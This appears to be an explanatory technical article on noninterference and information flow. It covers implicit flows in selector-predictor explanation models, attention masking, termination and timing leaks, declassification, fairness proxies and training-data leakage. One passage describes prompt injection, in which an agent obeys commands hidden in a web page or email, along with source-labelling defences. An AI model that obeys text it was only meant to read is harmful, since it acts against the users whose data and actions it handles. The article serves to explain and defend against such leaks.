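# Architectural guarantees that a model ignores inputs, and how implicit flows defeat them

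## What it means for a model to ignore an input

Engineers build some AI systems so that part of the input cannot affect the output. They delete a field from a record before the model reads it, block a passage inside the model, or pass only a short extract to the component that gives the answer. Such a guarantee is architectural, meaning that it should follow from how the parts connect, whatever the model has learned. Some of these designs provide the guarantee, but others leak information, often through an implicit flow, in which a decision such as which words to show depends on the material the system should ignore.

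In *Learning to Explain* (2018), Chen, Song and colleagues took a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative and looked for the words that led it to each label. They trained a selector, a network that reads the whole review and picks ten words, and a predictor, which receives those ten words and zeros in place of the rest. The reviews averaged 231 words, yet the predictor's label matched the original network's label for the full review more than 90% of the time. In related systems, the predictor's answer is the system's answer, and researchers often define the extract as the explanation, as Zheng, Booth and colleagues describe in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021). The reasoning is that the predictor never saw the other words, so they played no part in the answer.

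That conclusion does not follow, because the selector read all 231. Zheng and colleagues construct a selector that first classifies the review itself, then passes on the first word if the verdict is positive and the first two words if it is negative. The predictor only has to count the words, so it can be as accurate as a classifier with the full text, even if it receives only "The" or "The film". Such a code can also arise in training without anyone designing it. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained Chen and colleagues' method on images of handwritten digits and let the selector keep one pixel per image. The predictor still identified the digit correctly 96% of the time. The selector can convey the digit through its choice of pixel, even though that pixel's value reveals little about the digit.

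### An exact definition

The standard definition of "plays no part" is noninterference, which comes from Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), a paper about computers that several people share. In the simplest case, some users handle secrets, and the other users must learn nothing about what they do. Removing every command given by the users who handle secrets, from any sequence of commands, must not change what the other users see after the sequence runs. For example, if a user who handles secrets creates a file, another user who looks for it must still find nothing.

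A model that reads its input once and answers needs only a simpler form. Split the input into a permitted part L and a restricted part H (the letters stand for low and high secrecy), and write the output as f(L, H). Noninterference holds when

for all L, H and H′: f(L, H) = f(L, H′).

A model f ignores a restricted input H if changing H, with the remaining input L fixed, never changes the output. Equivalently, some function of L alone gives the same output as f for every L and H. Striking out H and substituting another value for it are equivalent tests if a blank counts as a possible value of H, because if every value of H gives the same output as a blank, any two values give the same output as each other.

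Whether the ten-word system satisfies noninterference depends on whether f is the predictor alone or the whole system. The predictor satisfies it trivially, since the unselected words never reach it. For the whole system, write S(x) for the positions the selector chose in review x, x_S for the words at those positions, and p for the predictor. The answer is p(S(x), x_S), so an unselected word can affect it by changing S(x). Because the selected positions vary between reviews, the condition for each review x is that any other review with the same ten words in the same ten places gets the same answer. Zheng and colleagues' counting selector fails this condition if a positive and a negative review both start with "The".

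Language models usually sample their output at random, so two runs on identical inputs can differ. For them the condition is that, for every L, H and H′, each possible output has the same probability under (L, H) as under (L, H′). Having the same set of possible outputs is not enough. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system that outputs either 0, or 1, or a secret bit h. Both outputs are possible whatever h is. But if the system picks among its three options with equal probability, it outputs 1 two times in three when h is 1 and one time in three when h is 0, so anyone who can run it repeatedly can learn h.

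*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) states a version of the condition that covers programs that may never finish. It applies to agents, which are programs in which a language model plans and calls software tools, and it lets restricted data influence only whether the program finishes. The statistical distance between the two output distributions (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) can be at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. For programs that always finish, the two distributions must therefore be equal.

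### Why a single run cannot show it

Many security rules apply to one run at a time. Clarkson and Schneider give the example "Never write to the network after reading a file", and a log with a read followed by a write proves a breach. But a log of one run cannot prove a breach of noninterference. Suppose a system received L and H and produced y. A system that always outputs y would leave the same record as one that outputs y for this H and something else for every other H, so the record does not show whether the system ignores H. Clarkson and Schneider introduced the name hyperproperty for conditions that hold or fail for the whole set of a system's possible runs. A model's own assurance that it disregarded a passage is also part of the output of one run, so it cannot establish that the model ignores the passage.

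Two runs can refute noninterference, though, which makes it what Clarkson and Schneider call a 2-safety property for deterministic systems. One can therefore prove it by combining the program with a copy of itself, giving both copies the same L while letting H differ, and showing that their outputs always agree. This turns a claim about pairs of runs into a claim about single runs of the combined program.

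A substitution test checks this property empirically. The tester holds L fixed, swaps H for H′ and compares the outputs. If the system is deterministic, one difference proves that its output depends on H, but matching outputs are very weak evidence that it ignores H. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the 221 unselected words of an average review can be filled in 10^884 ways, and a system that leaks only when one rare phrase appears will pass the test on almost any sample of them.

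When a model's outputs are random, two of them may differ even if changing the input had no effect. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, therefore use a statistical test. They sample many outputs before and after the change, compare them by similarity of meaning, and report an effect size and a p-value. A small p-value is good evidence of interference. A large one means the test found no difference at that sample size. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), on the same method, assumes a similarity measure that tracks meaning as people judge it, so the test could miss a model that leaked a secret bit by writing "large" instead of "big".

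Showing that a model ignores an input requires an argument that covers every possible input. Sometimes the architecture provides that argument. Sometimes a verifier can check the trained network instead. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019) divides the input space into regions that each allow every value of the sensitive variables, then verifies each region independently. A more modest option is to bound the information flow near one prompt. *GIF* (2026) does this for language models, with a computer-checked proof that, under certain smoothness assumptions around that prompt, its measure never falls below the true flow.

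### Three claims that sound alike

A model might score job applications that include a field for the applicant's sex. "The model ignores sex" could mean that its output does not depend on that field. This property, called noninterference, concerns a variable in a computation. If the field never reaches any part of the system, noninterference holds for every setting of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so further training cannot break it.

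Ignoring an input could also mean that the score carries no information about the applicant's sex. Withholding the sex field cannot guarantee this, because the result also depends on how sex relates to the other inputs among applicants. An application that lists a women's college or a year of maternity leave contains proxies, which are permitted inputs that carry information about the withheld one. A model without the sex field can still use them, and its scores will then differ between men and women. Goguen and Meseguer recognised this gap at the outset and said that their approach does not address the inference of unauthorised information from authorised information.

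Neither of these claims implies the other. Let L and H each be one bit, and let the output be 1 exactly when they differ. Changing H always flips the output, so the output depends on H. Yet if L is a fair coin toss independent of H, so is the output, and someone who sees only the output learns nothing about H. Someone who also sees L learns H exactly. Chen and colleagues include a continuous version of this case among their test problems, in which two inputs are each unrelated to the label alone but together determine its probability. Whether an output carries information also varies with the population. The same model's output may reveal nothing about sex in one pool of applicants and a good deal in another.

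The speaker may instead mean that the developers trained the model to disregard the field. This describes the model's training and perhaps its behaviour on a test set. Such training can work well but guarantees nothing about untested inputs. It also does not show that the information is gone. Russinovich (2026), in *What the Model Cannot See*, found that text a model had learned to ignore in its answers could remain readable in its internal activity.

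Only the claim about dependence is purely architectural. Most disputes over "ignoring" arise because people have evidence for one of these claims but assert another.

### Who wants the guarantee

People who have to justify decisions want noninterference so that they can explain them. Chen and colleagues mention medicine, financial markets and criminal justice as examples. Someone who names ten words in a review as the reason for a model's verdict is claiming noninterference for the other words, at least for that review.

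Blind assessment of job applications is one case where people want a model to ignore an input. Certification of the kind in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification* addresses whether the model's output depends on the sensitive variables. Ruling out that dependence is useful because it prevents the crudest discrimination, but many people who ask for a blind assessor want scores that don't correlate with the sensitive attribute, even through other inputs.

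For confidentiality, H is a secret and the output is whatever an outsider can observe. For example, an assistant with access to a mailbox may read a private message but must not pass it to the wrong recipient. The same equation applies to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in a web page or an email and the agent obeys text that it should only have read. In this case, H is the untrusted text, and the outputs that matter are the agent's actions. Garby and colleagues cover both concerns with one definition by giving data one mark for secrecy and another for untrustworthiness.

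Strict noninterference is often too strict for a useful system. An assistant that summarises email, for example, has to let the email influence the summary. Practical designs therefore allow declassification, a deliberate and stated exception that releases some restricted information. The guarantee then covers everything except what the exception releases.

Ignoring an input can also be a bug. *An Abstract Interpretation Framework for Input Data Usage*, by Urban and Müller, describes how to detect input data that a data analysis program drops by mistake, an error that can produce plausible but wrong results.

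### The constructions

The simplest construction is deletion: someone removes or blanks the restricted input before the model runs. It needs no knowledge of the model's insides.

Blocking text inside the model does need some. Most current language models are built on the transformer, a design that cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, the activations, for each token's position. A stack of layers updates these activations step by step. Much of the work in a layer treats each position separately. Attention is the operation that connects them. From its activations each position computes three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. Position i compares its query with the key of each position j to get a score,

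score(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √d,

where d is the length of the lists. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and rescales them into weights that add up to 1. Position i then takes in the average of the values v_j under those weights.

An attention mask marks which positions may read which others. *Can AI Keep a Secret?* (2025) gives every token a trust label and adds minus infinity to the score wherever a position would read one with a higher label. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the attention weight is exactly zero. Russinovich points out that attention is the only operation in a pure transformer that moves information between positions, so a mask that closes every path out of a passage, in every layer, yields strict noninterference. When Russinovich replaced blocked passages with others of the same length, all activations outside them stayed identical to the last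 bit. The equal length matters because the length of a hidden passage can itself be informative.

Selectors with predictors are the arrangement of the film-review example. The predictor sees only the selected inputs, and the selector sees everything.

A bottleneck replaces the selection with a narrow intermediate representation, such as a short list of named concepts or a written summary, and the predictor receives information about the input only through it. The narrowness limits how much information gets through but does not by itself determine which information, because the component that fills the bottleneck processes the whole input.

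Agents need a different approach because they read and act repeatedly. The designer labels data by its source, gives every computed result the labels of all its inputs, and places checks in ordinary program code before sensitive actions. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) proposes such a defence for private data. An attacker in the same conversation can manipulate the model's judgement of what is sensitive, so the code instead consults records such as an email's sender field or a document's access list before releasing anything.

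## How programs leak information through their branches

A program can pass on a secret without ever copying it. Suppose that h is a secret variable holding 0 or 1, that l is a public variable which outsiders can read, and that := stores a value in a variable. The statement

l := h

copies the secret. The statement

if h = 1 then l := 1 else l := 0

copies only the constants 1 and 0, which anyone may know, yet l ends up equal to h. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, calls a leak by copying an explicit flow and a leak by branching an implicit flow.

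Implicit flows can even come from statements that never run. In Denning's example, "if a = 0 then b := 0", suppose b starts at 1. If b is still 1 afterwards, the assignment did not run, so a reader of b learns that a was not 0. Tracking data copied from one variable to another would miss this leak, because the program never copies a into b.

A program can leak more than one bit. *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* (Smith, 2007) gives a program that starts with an array of zeros, writes a 1 at the position whose number is the secret, and then scans the array for the 1. The program writes the same value whatever the secret is, but the position of that value reveals the secret.

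### Labels for data and for control

Denning's remedy starts by labelling every variable and stating which flows between labels are allowed. With two labels, low for public and high for secret, information may flow from low to high but not from high to low. Labels can also combine categories, such as medical, financial and criminal. Medical information may then enter a file labelled "medical and financial" but not one labelled only "financial".

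Denning argues that any consistent scheme of this kind can be treated as a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a join (the lowest label at or above both) and a meet (the highest label at or below both). The join is the right label for a computed result. For example, after c := a + b, c holds information from both a and b, so its label must be at least the join of theirs.

Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, turned the lattice into a check that a compiler can make before the program runs. For a branch, the compiler checks that information may flow from the join of the labels in the condition to the meet of the labels of all variables assigned in either arm. Their sample program reads a public flag and a secret number, and when the flag is set, it adds 1 to a public count and the number to a secret total. The program passes because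 the flag is public. If the flag were secret, the compiler would reject the program because the count would reveal how many flags were set.

The check rejects some harmless programs. Take

if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z

where z is secret and y and x are public. The assignment can never run, but the compiler rejects the program anyway because the text contains a forbidden flow. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. A perfect checker would have to say whether "if f(x) halts then y := 0" leaks x, and that would solve the halting problem, which no program can do in general.

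Fenton, whose work Denning describes, found a way to apply the same idea while a program runs. A computer's program counter records which instruction comes next, and Fenton gave it its own label. When the program enters a branch, the machine raises this label to its join with the condition's label, and it restores the old label when the program leaves the branch. The machine treats any value assigned inside the branch as carrying the program counter's label as well as its own. In "if h = 1 then l := 1 else l := 0", the constants 1 and 0 therefore count as secret, and the machine blocks the assignment to l. *Stack-based access control and secure information flow* describes the program's control state as an extra, implicit variable whose level needs tracking like any other variable's.

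### The typing rule for "if"

A type system is a set of rules that a compiler applies to each piece of a program, usually to catch mistakes such as adding a number to a word. Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996), in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, rewrote the Dennings' checks as a type system whose types are security levels. An expression has type τ if it reads only variables at level τ or below. A command has type τ cmd if it assigns only to variables at level τ or above. The rule for a branch is:

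if e has type τ, and c and c′ both have type τ cmd, then "if e then c else c′" has type τ cmd.

A command that runs under a condition of level τ may write only to variables at τ or higher. If h is high and l is low, no choice of τ works for the leaking branch: τ can't be low because the condition reads h, and it can't be high because both arms write to l. The rule does accept a branch whose condition is low and whose arms write to a high variable, because the compiler may treat a low expression as a high one.

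Denning and Denning proved that their compiler certifies only secure programs, but they described flows only informally. Other researchers attached labels to values during execution and proved that the compile-time rules agreed with those labels. Volpano and colleagues object that this doesn't show the labels themselves are right. They prove a theorem that uses no run-time labels. If a well-typed program runs from two starting memories that agree on every variable at level τ or below, and both runs finish, the final memories also agree on those variables. When τ is low, this is noninterference for runs that finish.

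The proof goes through the program piece by piece. If a branch has a low condition, both runs compute it from variables that have the same values in each run, so they take the same arm. If the condition is high, the runs may take different arms, but neither arm can write to a low variable, so the low variables keep their values.

The theorem covers only deterministic programs. It fails if a program stores a random number in a public variable, so randomised systems need the probabilistic condition given earlier.

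### Why tracking the executed path fails

Fixed labels suit programs that declare a level for every variable, but many programs, including most web code, do not. A monitor can instead change labels as the program runs, marking a variable secret when secret data enters it or when it is assigned under a secret condition. This approach can still leak secrets, even with a program-counter label, as the following program shows. Only h starts out secret.

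x := 0; y := 0
if h = 1 then x := 1
if x = 0 then y := 1

| Step | Run with h = 0 | Run with h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x := 0; y := 0 | x = 0, public; y = 0, public | x = 0, public; y = 0, public |
| if h = 1 then x := 1 | skipped; x = 0, still public | x = 1, now secret |
| if x = 0 then y := 1 | y = 1, public | skipped; y = 0, still public |

At the end, y equals 1 − h in both runs, but the monitor never marks y secret. In the run where h is 0, x keeps its value because h was not 1, so x now carries information about h. The monitor still treats x as public because it raises labels only when an assignment runs, and none did. The second branch then tests x and copies the secret into y.

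Denning, who credits the example to Fenton, shows that the leak also survives when the program is split between two processes. One process reads the secret, sets x and ends. A new process then tests x and sets y. A rule that a process's label may only rise does not prevent this, because the label disappears when the process ends. In *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript*, Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues use the term "hidden implicit flows" for flows that come from not executing a branch.

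In one repair, Denning's compiler finds every variable that either arm of a branch could assign and inserts instructions that raise those variables' labels whichever arm runs. In the example, x becomes secret even when h is 0, so the assignment to y happens under a secret condition and y becomes secret too. This repair requires access to the code in the arm that does not run.

*Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis* (Austin and Flanagan, 2009) presents a way to check programs in languages such as JavaScript without analyzing them in advance. Under its no-sensitive-upgrade rule, a program stops when it tries to assign to a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. The example stops at x := 1 when h is 1 and finishes with y = 1 when h is 0. Every run that finishes therefore has the same y, so y reveals nothing about h.

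The rule also stops harmless programs. Austin and Flanagan's follow-up, *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (2009), gives one that amounts to this:

y := 1; if h = 1 then y := 0; y := 1; return y

The program always returns 1, but when h is 1 the rule stops it before it can return. The follow-up therefore adds a third label, "partially leaked", for a variable that is secret in this run but might be public in another. The program stops only if it uses such a variable in a sensitive operation such as a branch. Here the final assignment overwrites y with a public constant, so the program finishes. Austin and Flanagan prove that any run that finishes under the stricter rule also finishes under this one.

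Russo and Sabelfeld argue in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis* that when labels can change, a monitor that works only at run time, however refined, must either miss some leaks or stop some programs that an analysis of their full text would accept.

### Comparing two copies

Self-composition, the two-copy method described earlier, needs no labels. For the program in the table, a verifier finds that y ends as 1 in a copy with h = 0 and as 0 in a copy with h = 1, which exposes the leak. The harmless program that always returns 1 passes, and so does the Dennings' program with the assignment that can never run.

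The method is more precise than a type system because it compares the program's results, while a type system examines only the program's form. It is also much more work. A type system can check each statement once, but the verifier has to reason about the values that variables take, including after loops that may run a different number of times in the two copies. Because of the halting problem, there is still no method that can determine for every program whether it leaks.

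If one copy runs forever, the program never reaches the comparison, so the comparison cannot fail. The basic form of the method therefore does not cover anything a program reveals by failing to finish, and neither does the theorem of Volpano and colleagues.

### Leaks through termination and timing

A program that loops forever if h is 0 and otherwise sets l to 0 satisfies the theorem, because l is 0 whenever the program finishes. But an observer who sees it finish learns that h was not 0. The no-sensitive-upgrade rule has the same weakness, since an observer who sees a program stop early learns that the secret condition held. Denning had already noticed that a program could be written to commit security violations in order to send a message to anyone who reads the log of aborted operations.

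Researchers often excused this leak as at most one bit per run. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues (2008), in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, showed that the excuse fails once a program can produce output along the way:

for i = 0 to the largest possible number:
  output i
  if i = secret then loop forever

The program prints increasing numbers to a public output and hangs when it reaches the secret, so the last number printed is the secret. The Dennings' rules accept this program because the counting loop does not depend on the secret and the inner branch assigns nothing. Askarov and colleagues report that three established tools, Jif, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner, also accept it.

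They also prove that an attacker restricted to this channel can do no better than such a brute-force search, in the sense that no accepted program can reliably reveal a secret in time polynomial in the secret's length. The protection therefore depends on how long the secret is. A program of this kind can leak a 32-bit number in under six seconds, but each extra bit doubles the time, so a 128-bit key would take about 10^22 years at the same speed.

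A program's running time can reveal more than whether it terminates. If a program does a long calculation when h is 1, skips it when h is 0, and then sets l to 0 either way, the value of l is harmless but the delay reveals h. A proof of noninterference covers only the outputs its author chose to model, so it can miss this leak. Denning deliberately left such covert channels out of the lattice model, which was a reasonable way to make progress in 1976. However, *Timing- and Termination-Sensitive Secure Information Flow* notes that attacks through these channels are known to work in practice and are likely to become more attractive as defences against ordinary leaks improve.

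### Releasing information on purpose

A password checker must reveal to a stranger whether a guess is correct. That answer depends on the password, so any working checker violates noninterference. The usual solution is declassification, the kind of stated exception described earlier, but it is then hard to say exactly what the system still guarantees. Volpano and colleagues considered adding an operator that only relabels a value, and concluded that their theorem would not hold with it.

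Delimited release recovers an exact statement. The programmer names an expression e whose value may become public, and the condition becomes

f(L, H) = f(L, H′) whenever e(L, H) = e(L, H′).

Delimited release allows the output to reveal only the value of e on the original inputs. Suppose e is the average salary in a payroll. A program that overwrites every salary with the first employee's and then releases the average reveals that employee's salary. This violates delimited release, because two payrolls with the same original average can produce different outputs.

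Even a well-chosen e may be dangerous if an attacker can influence when or how it is released. Robust declassification requires that an attacker who tampers with untrusted inputs learn no more secrets than one who only watches. In a password checker, the untrusted input is the guess, and an attacker with unlimited guesses will eventually find the password.

Gouni, Pfenning and Aldrich (2026), in *The Duality of Information Flow*, criticise the standard way of enforcing this, which uses a built-in release operation that accepts only trusted data. The programmer can satisfy it by endorsing the guess, which means relabelling it as trusted, but this doesn't limit how many guesses can follow. Their own type system has two kinds of label: dependencies, which record what a result depends on, and anti-dependencies, which record what must not be involved where the result is used. Their password checker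 returns an answer that no untrusted computation may use. A separate rate-limiting function can lift that restriction, so untrusted guesses have to go through the limiter to be checked.

Anti-dependencies also guard against untrusted influence through branches. Requiring a function's argument to be trusted is not enough, because a program can pass the trusted constant "true" in one arm of a branch and the trusted constant "false" in the other, while untrusted data determines which arm runs. An anti-dependency applies to the call's whole context, including the branch condition.

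Most earlier work weakened noninterference to allow deliberate release. Gouni and colleagues keep it at full strength by letting a module (a unit of code with a fixed interface) define its own labels. Outside the password module, "secret" is an opaque name, and every computation that touches the password carries it. Inside, the name can stand for an empty set of labels, so the module can release the result of a comparison without breaking any rule. They have checked their results in the proof language Lean. Under their theorem, code outside the module can remove a label only through functions that the module provides. Release can still do harm, because someone has to decide what those functions should reveal, and each answered guess still reveals something about the password.

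Termination leaks can be treated the same way. *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification*, by Bay and Askarov, proposes a compromise for systems that mix trusted and untrusted code, treating a leak through termination as a kind of declassification that a policy can allow or refuse.

### Counting the bits

When some leakage is unavoidable, it helps to know how much. If an observer can distinguish N possible outcomes of a run, the run reveals at most log2 N bits about the secret. To see why, fix the public input, let the secret vary at random, and write Y for the outcome. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. The information that Y carries about the secret is

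entropy(Y) − entropy(Y given the secret) ≤ entropy(Y) ≤ log2 N.

The bound is exact when the secret determines the outcome and all N outcomes are equally likely. Over k runs there are at most N^k sequences of outcomes, so the program leaks at most k log2 N bits in total.

The one-bit limit applies only when a program has two observable outcomes, such as finishing or hanging, because log2 2 = 1. The counting program can hang after any of its outputs, so with a 32-bit secret it has 2^32 outcomes and can reveal all 32 bits. Similarly, an observer who can distinguish a thousand different delays may learn up to 10 bits per run.

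The true leak is often far below the bound. If a four-digit PIN is equally likely to be any of 10,000 numbers, the answer to one guess reveals about 0.0015 bits on average, because it is almost always "no". Ten thousand guesses still reveal the whole PIN, so Gouni and colleagues' rate limiter matters because it restricts k. A small bound is also not enough if the secret is small, since one bit can reveal whether a medical test came back positive.

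### A selector is a branch

These ideas carry over directly to the selectors and predictors described earlier. Zheng and colleagues' counting selector is this program:

if the review is positive then S := {1} else S := {1, 2}

The condition depends on the whole review, so the program-counter label is high inside both branches. This makes the selection S secret, even though the values assigned to it, {1} and {1, 2}, are constants.

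The blanks also leak information. One can think of the input to Chen and colleagues' predictor as a row of zeros, z, which the selector fills in by running "if word i is chosen then z_i := x_i" for each position i. If word i is not chosen, the branch is not taken and z_i stays at zero. A monitor that follows only executed statements therefore leaves z_i public, even though the zero reveals that the selector read the review and did not choose word i. Splitting the system into two networks does not prevent this leak, just as splitting Fenton's program into two processes did not. If engineers restart tracking at the predictor, they lose the label under which the selector made its choice.

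In declassification terms, the system releases both the ten selected words and S, the set of their positions. People who treat the words as the full explanation assume that it releases only the words. A selector that picks ten positions from a 231-word review can choose among about 10^17 sets, so S alone can carry up to 56 bits, while a positive or negative verdict needs only one.

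## Withholding an input before the model runs

An employer can delete the column for sex before a model reads job applications, or a hospital can delete a patient's name from a note. If d(L, H) is what remains after the deletion and g is the model, the system outputs g(d(L, H)). When the deletion always leaves exactly L, the output is g(L), so noninterference holds for any g.

The guarantee then holds for every possible model exactly when d(L, H) = d(L, H′) for all L, H and H′, because some model could react to any difference between two redacted records. Dropping a fixed column passes this test. Blacking out a name with a bar of the same length fails it. A clerk who deletes the paragraph on medical history only when it mentions a serious illness also fails, because the gap reveals that there was one. This is an implicit flow, with the clerk's decision as the branch. Software that searches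 free text for personal details has the same weakness, since it must read H to decide what to cut.

Some programs can't drop the restricted input because they need it for another purpose. The official program that German employers use to deduct wage tax asks for the employee's religion because it also computes church tax. Teuber and Beckert (2023), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, checked whether religion could also affect the wage tax, perhaps through a programming error. They could not test every combination of the program's 35 inputs, 21 of which can be any integer, but an automatic analysis of the code proved noninterference for the versions from 2015 to 2023.

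### Proxies

Fairness researchers call the deletion of a protected attribute "fairness through unawareness". Even a single proxy can undo most of its effect.

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 job applicants, half are men. Of the 500 men, 450 went to North School and 50 to South School, and for the women the numbers are reversed. Past managers hired every man and no woman. A model trained on those decisions with the sex field reproduces them perfectly. Without the sex field, the most accurate model hires everyone from North School, which means 450 men and 50 women. Noninterference holds for the sex field, yet the model hires 90% of the men and 10% of the women.

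Several proxies together do better. Suppose each one matches sex 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and the model follows the majority:

| What the model receives | Decisions that match the applicant's sex |
|---|---|
| The sex field | 100% |
| One proxy | 90% |
| Three proxies | 97.2% |
| Five proxies | 99.1% |

Real proxies overlap, so each extra one usually adds less than this. But real records also have far more than five fields.

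Teuber and Beckert prove that if the protected attribute is statistically independent of all the other inputs taken together, noninterference implies demographic parity, meaning that each outcome is equally likely in every group. Deleting the attribute therefore equalises outcomes in that case, but few real datasets meet the condition.

### Race in medical images

Neural networks can be trained to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone, although radiologists generally assumed that X-rays do not show it. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) measured this by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random member of a group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on chest and other X-rays, including on data from hospitals that had not supplied the training images,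 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms.

The obvious explanations did not account for this. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Gichoya and colleagues also could not find one region to delete. In most cases a ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole, and even images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels did better than chance.

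Later work suggests that models detect race partly from how hospitals take the images. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite a study by Lotter in which recording parameters such as the angle of view contributed heavily, and one by Burns and colleagues that identified race from the distribution of grey levels alone. *RadDiff* (2026) also attributes the effect largely to non-biological confounders. For heart ultrasound videos, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports weaker predictions of race that transferred poorly between institutions. These findings are hard to reconcile with the original study, in which models still predicted race well on images from a single machine or hospital. Deleting the race column fails whatever the cause, but the cause matters for choosing a remedy,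 since a hospital can standardise its equipment but not its patients' bodies.

Sutariya and Petersen tried two ways of removing parts of the image: blanking everything outside the lungs and cropping to the lungs. They trained a model to diagnose disease, froze it, and trained a classifier to predict race from its internal activations. On test images from the original dataset, neither method made a real difference to the AUC for race, which was about 0.64. On a second dataset, the AUC fell from 0.623 to 0.566 with blanking and to 0.593 with cropping. Blanking also made the diagnoses worse on that dataset, while cropping hardly affected them.

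A model that carries information about race may not use it, and Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, note that it is unclear how to tell. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, subtracted from each model's activations everything that a linear formula could predict from race. Before the subtraction, a linear classifier could tell Black from White patients with an average AUC of 0.83, but the subtraction lowered the AUC for medical findings by only 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to read from the activations (AUC 0.774), but removing it lowered the AUC for findings by 0.018. This is good evidence against heavy linear use of race, but weaker evidence against other kinds of use, because a small neural network could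 still read race from the remaining activations with an AUC of 0.91.

The problem extends beyond images. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

### Looking for the proxy inside the program

Noninterference for a deleted column cannot detect proxies, because the column is not there to vary. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, therefore apply the idea to values that a program computes along the way. They split a program into a part that computes some intermediate value X and a remainder that receives X together with the original inputs. The program has *proxy use* of a protected attribute Z if some split meets two conditions:

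- X is a proxy for Z, meaning that in the population each can be computed from the other.
- X influences the output, meaning that changing X while holding the other inputs fixed can change the result.

The first condition requires prediction in both directions. A full purchase history may predict pregnancy, but knowing that someone is pregnant is not enough to predict their full purchase history. If prediction in one direction were enough, almost any model with rich inputs would count as using a proxy. The second condition is interference, applied to an intermediate value instead of an input.

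The main example is a retailer that infers pregnancy from purchases and advertises baby products to those customers. To hide this, it also advertises to customers who are not pregnant and rarely look at adverts, so that receiving adverts has no statistical link with pregnancy. The retailer never had a pregnancy field to delete, but its program still contains a test that in effect checks whether a customer is pregnant, and the result affects the output.

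Real proxies are imperfect, so Datta and colleagues also measure their strength:

1 − [entropy(X given Z) + entropy(Z given X)] / entropy(X and Z together).

The score is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 for an unrelated value. The school in the hiring example scores 1 − (0.469 + 0.469)/1.469, or about 0.36, which is low for a field that matches sex 90% of the time. An auditor who sets the threshold at 0.5 would miss it. Influence is how often the decision changes when a person's value of X is replaced with another random person's. For the school, the decision changes half the time.

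The definition depends on how the program is written, and Datta and colleagues prove that it must. Suppose a program outputs 1 when a bit X differs from Z, and so uses Z. In a population where X always equals Z, a programmer can replace Z with X. A reasonable definition should still find use of Z, because X predicts Z perfectly. But the program now compares X with itself and always outputs 0, just like a program that outputs 0 without reading any input. No definition based only on inputs and outputs can classify both programs correctly.

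As a result, two programs with identical behaviour can get different verdicts. The method suits the decision trees, linear models and random forests it was tested on. It is harder to apply to a neural network, which may spread a concept such as pregnancy over many numbers. Someone also has to judge which proxies are acceptable, since a lender may have good reason to use income even if it is a proxy for health. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) applies the same definition to discrimination.

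### Including the causes of the inputs

Teuber and Beckert take another route, which is to enlarge the program. They add a causal model, a set of equations for how the protected attribute affects the other inputs, and test noninterference on the whole. In their example, a car insurer wants to charge aggressive drivers more but cannot observe aggression. It can observe engine power, which follows

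engine power = 3 × gender + 8 × aggression,

where gender is 0 or 1 and aggression runs from 0 to 1. Accident risk depends only on aggression. If the insurer uses engine power alone, drivers with gender 1 pay more than equally aggressive drivers with gender 0. If it also knows gender, it can subtract 3 × gender and recover aggression exactly.

Teuber and Beckert's measure, fairness spread, is in this case the probability that a random driver would have received a different decision if their gender had been different. It is 0.36 for the classifier that never sees gender and 0 for the one that uses it. Here, withholding gender causes the unequal treatment it was supposed to prevent. This conclusion depends on the accuracy of their equations, which they offer purely as an illustration.

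### Training data is also an input

A model's output depends on its training data as well as on what it receives at run time. If a company trains an assistant on all its internal documents, an employee who cannot open the merger plan may still get its contents from the assistant. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) found that models often memorise rare details unrelated to their task, even while their performance on unseen data is still improving. The usual precautions against overtraining therefore do not prevent this memorisation.

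Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, extend noninterference to cover this. Let f(x, D, U) be the answer to query x for a group of users U, from a system with document collection D. Let D_U be the documents that everyone in U may read. The condition is:

if D_U = D′_U, then f(x, D, U) and f(x, D′, U) have the same probability distribution.

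The permitted input is now the query and the readable documents, and the restricted input is every other document. A single model trained on the whole collection generally does not meet the condition.

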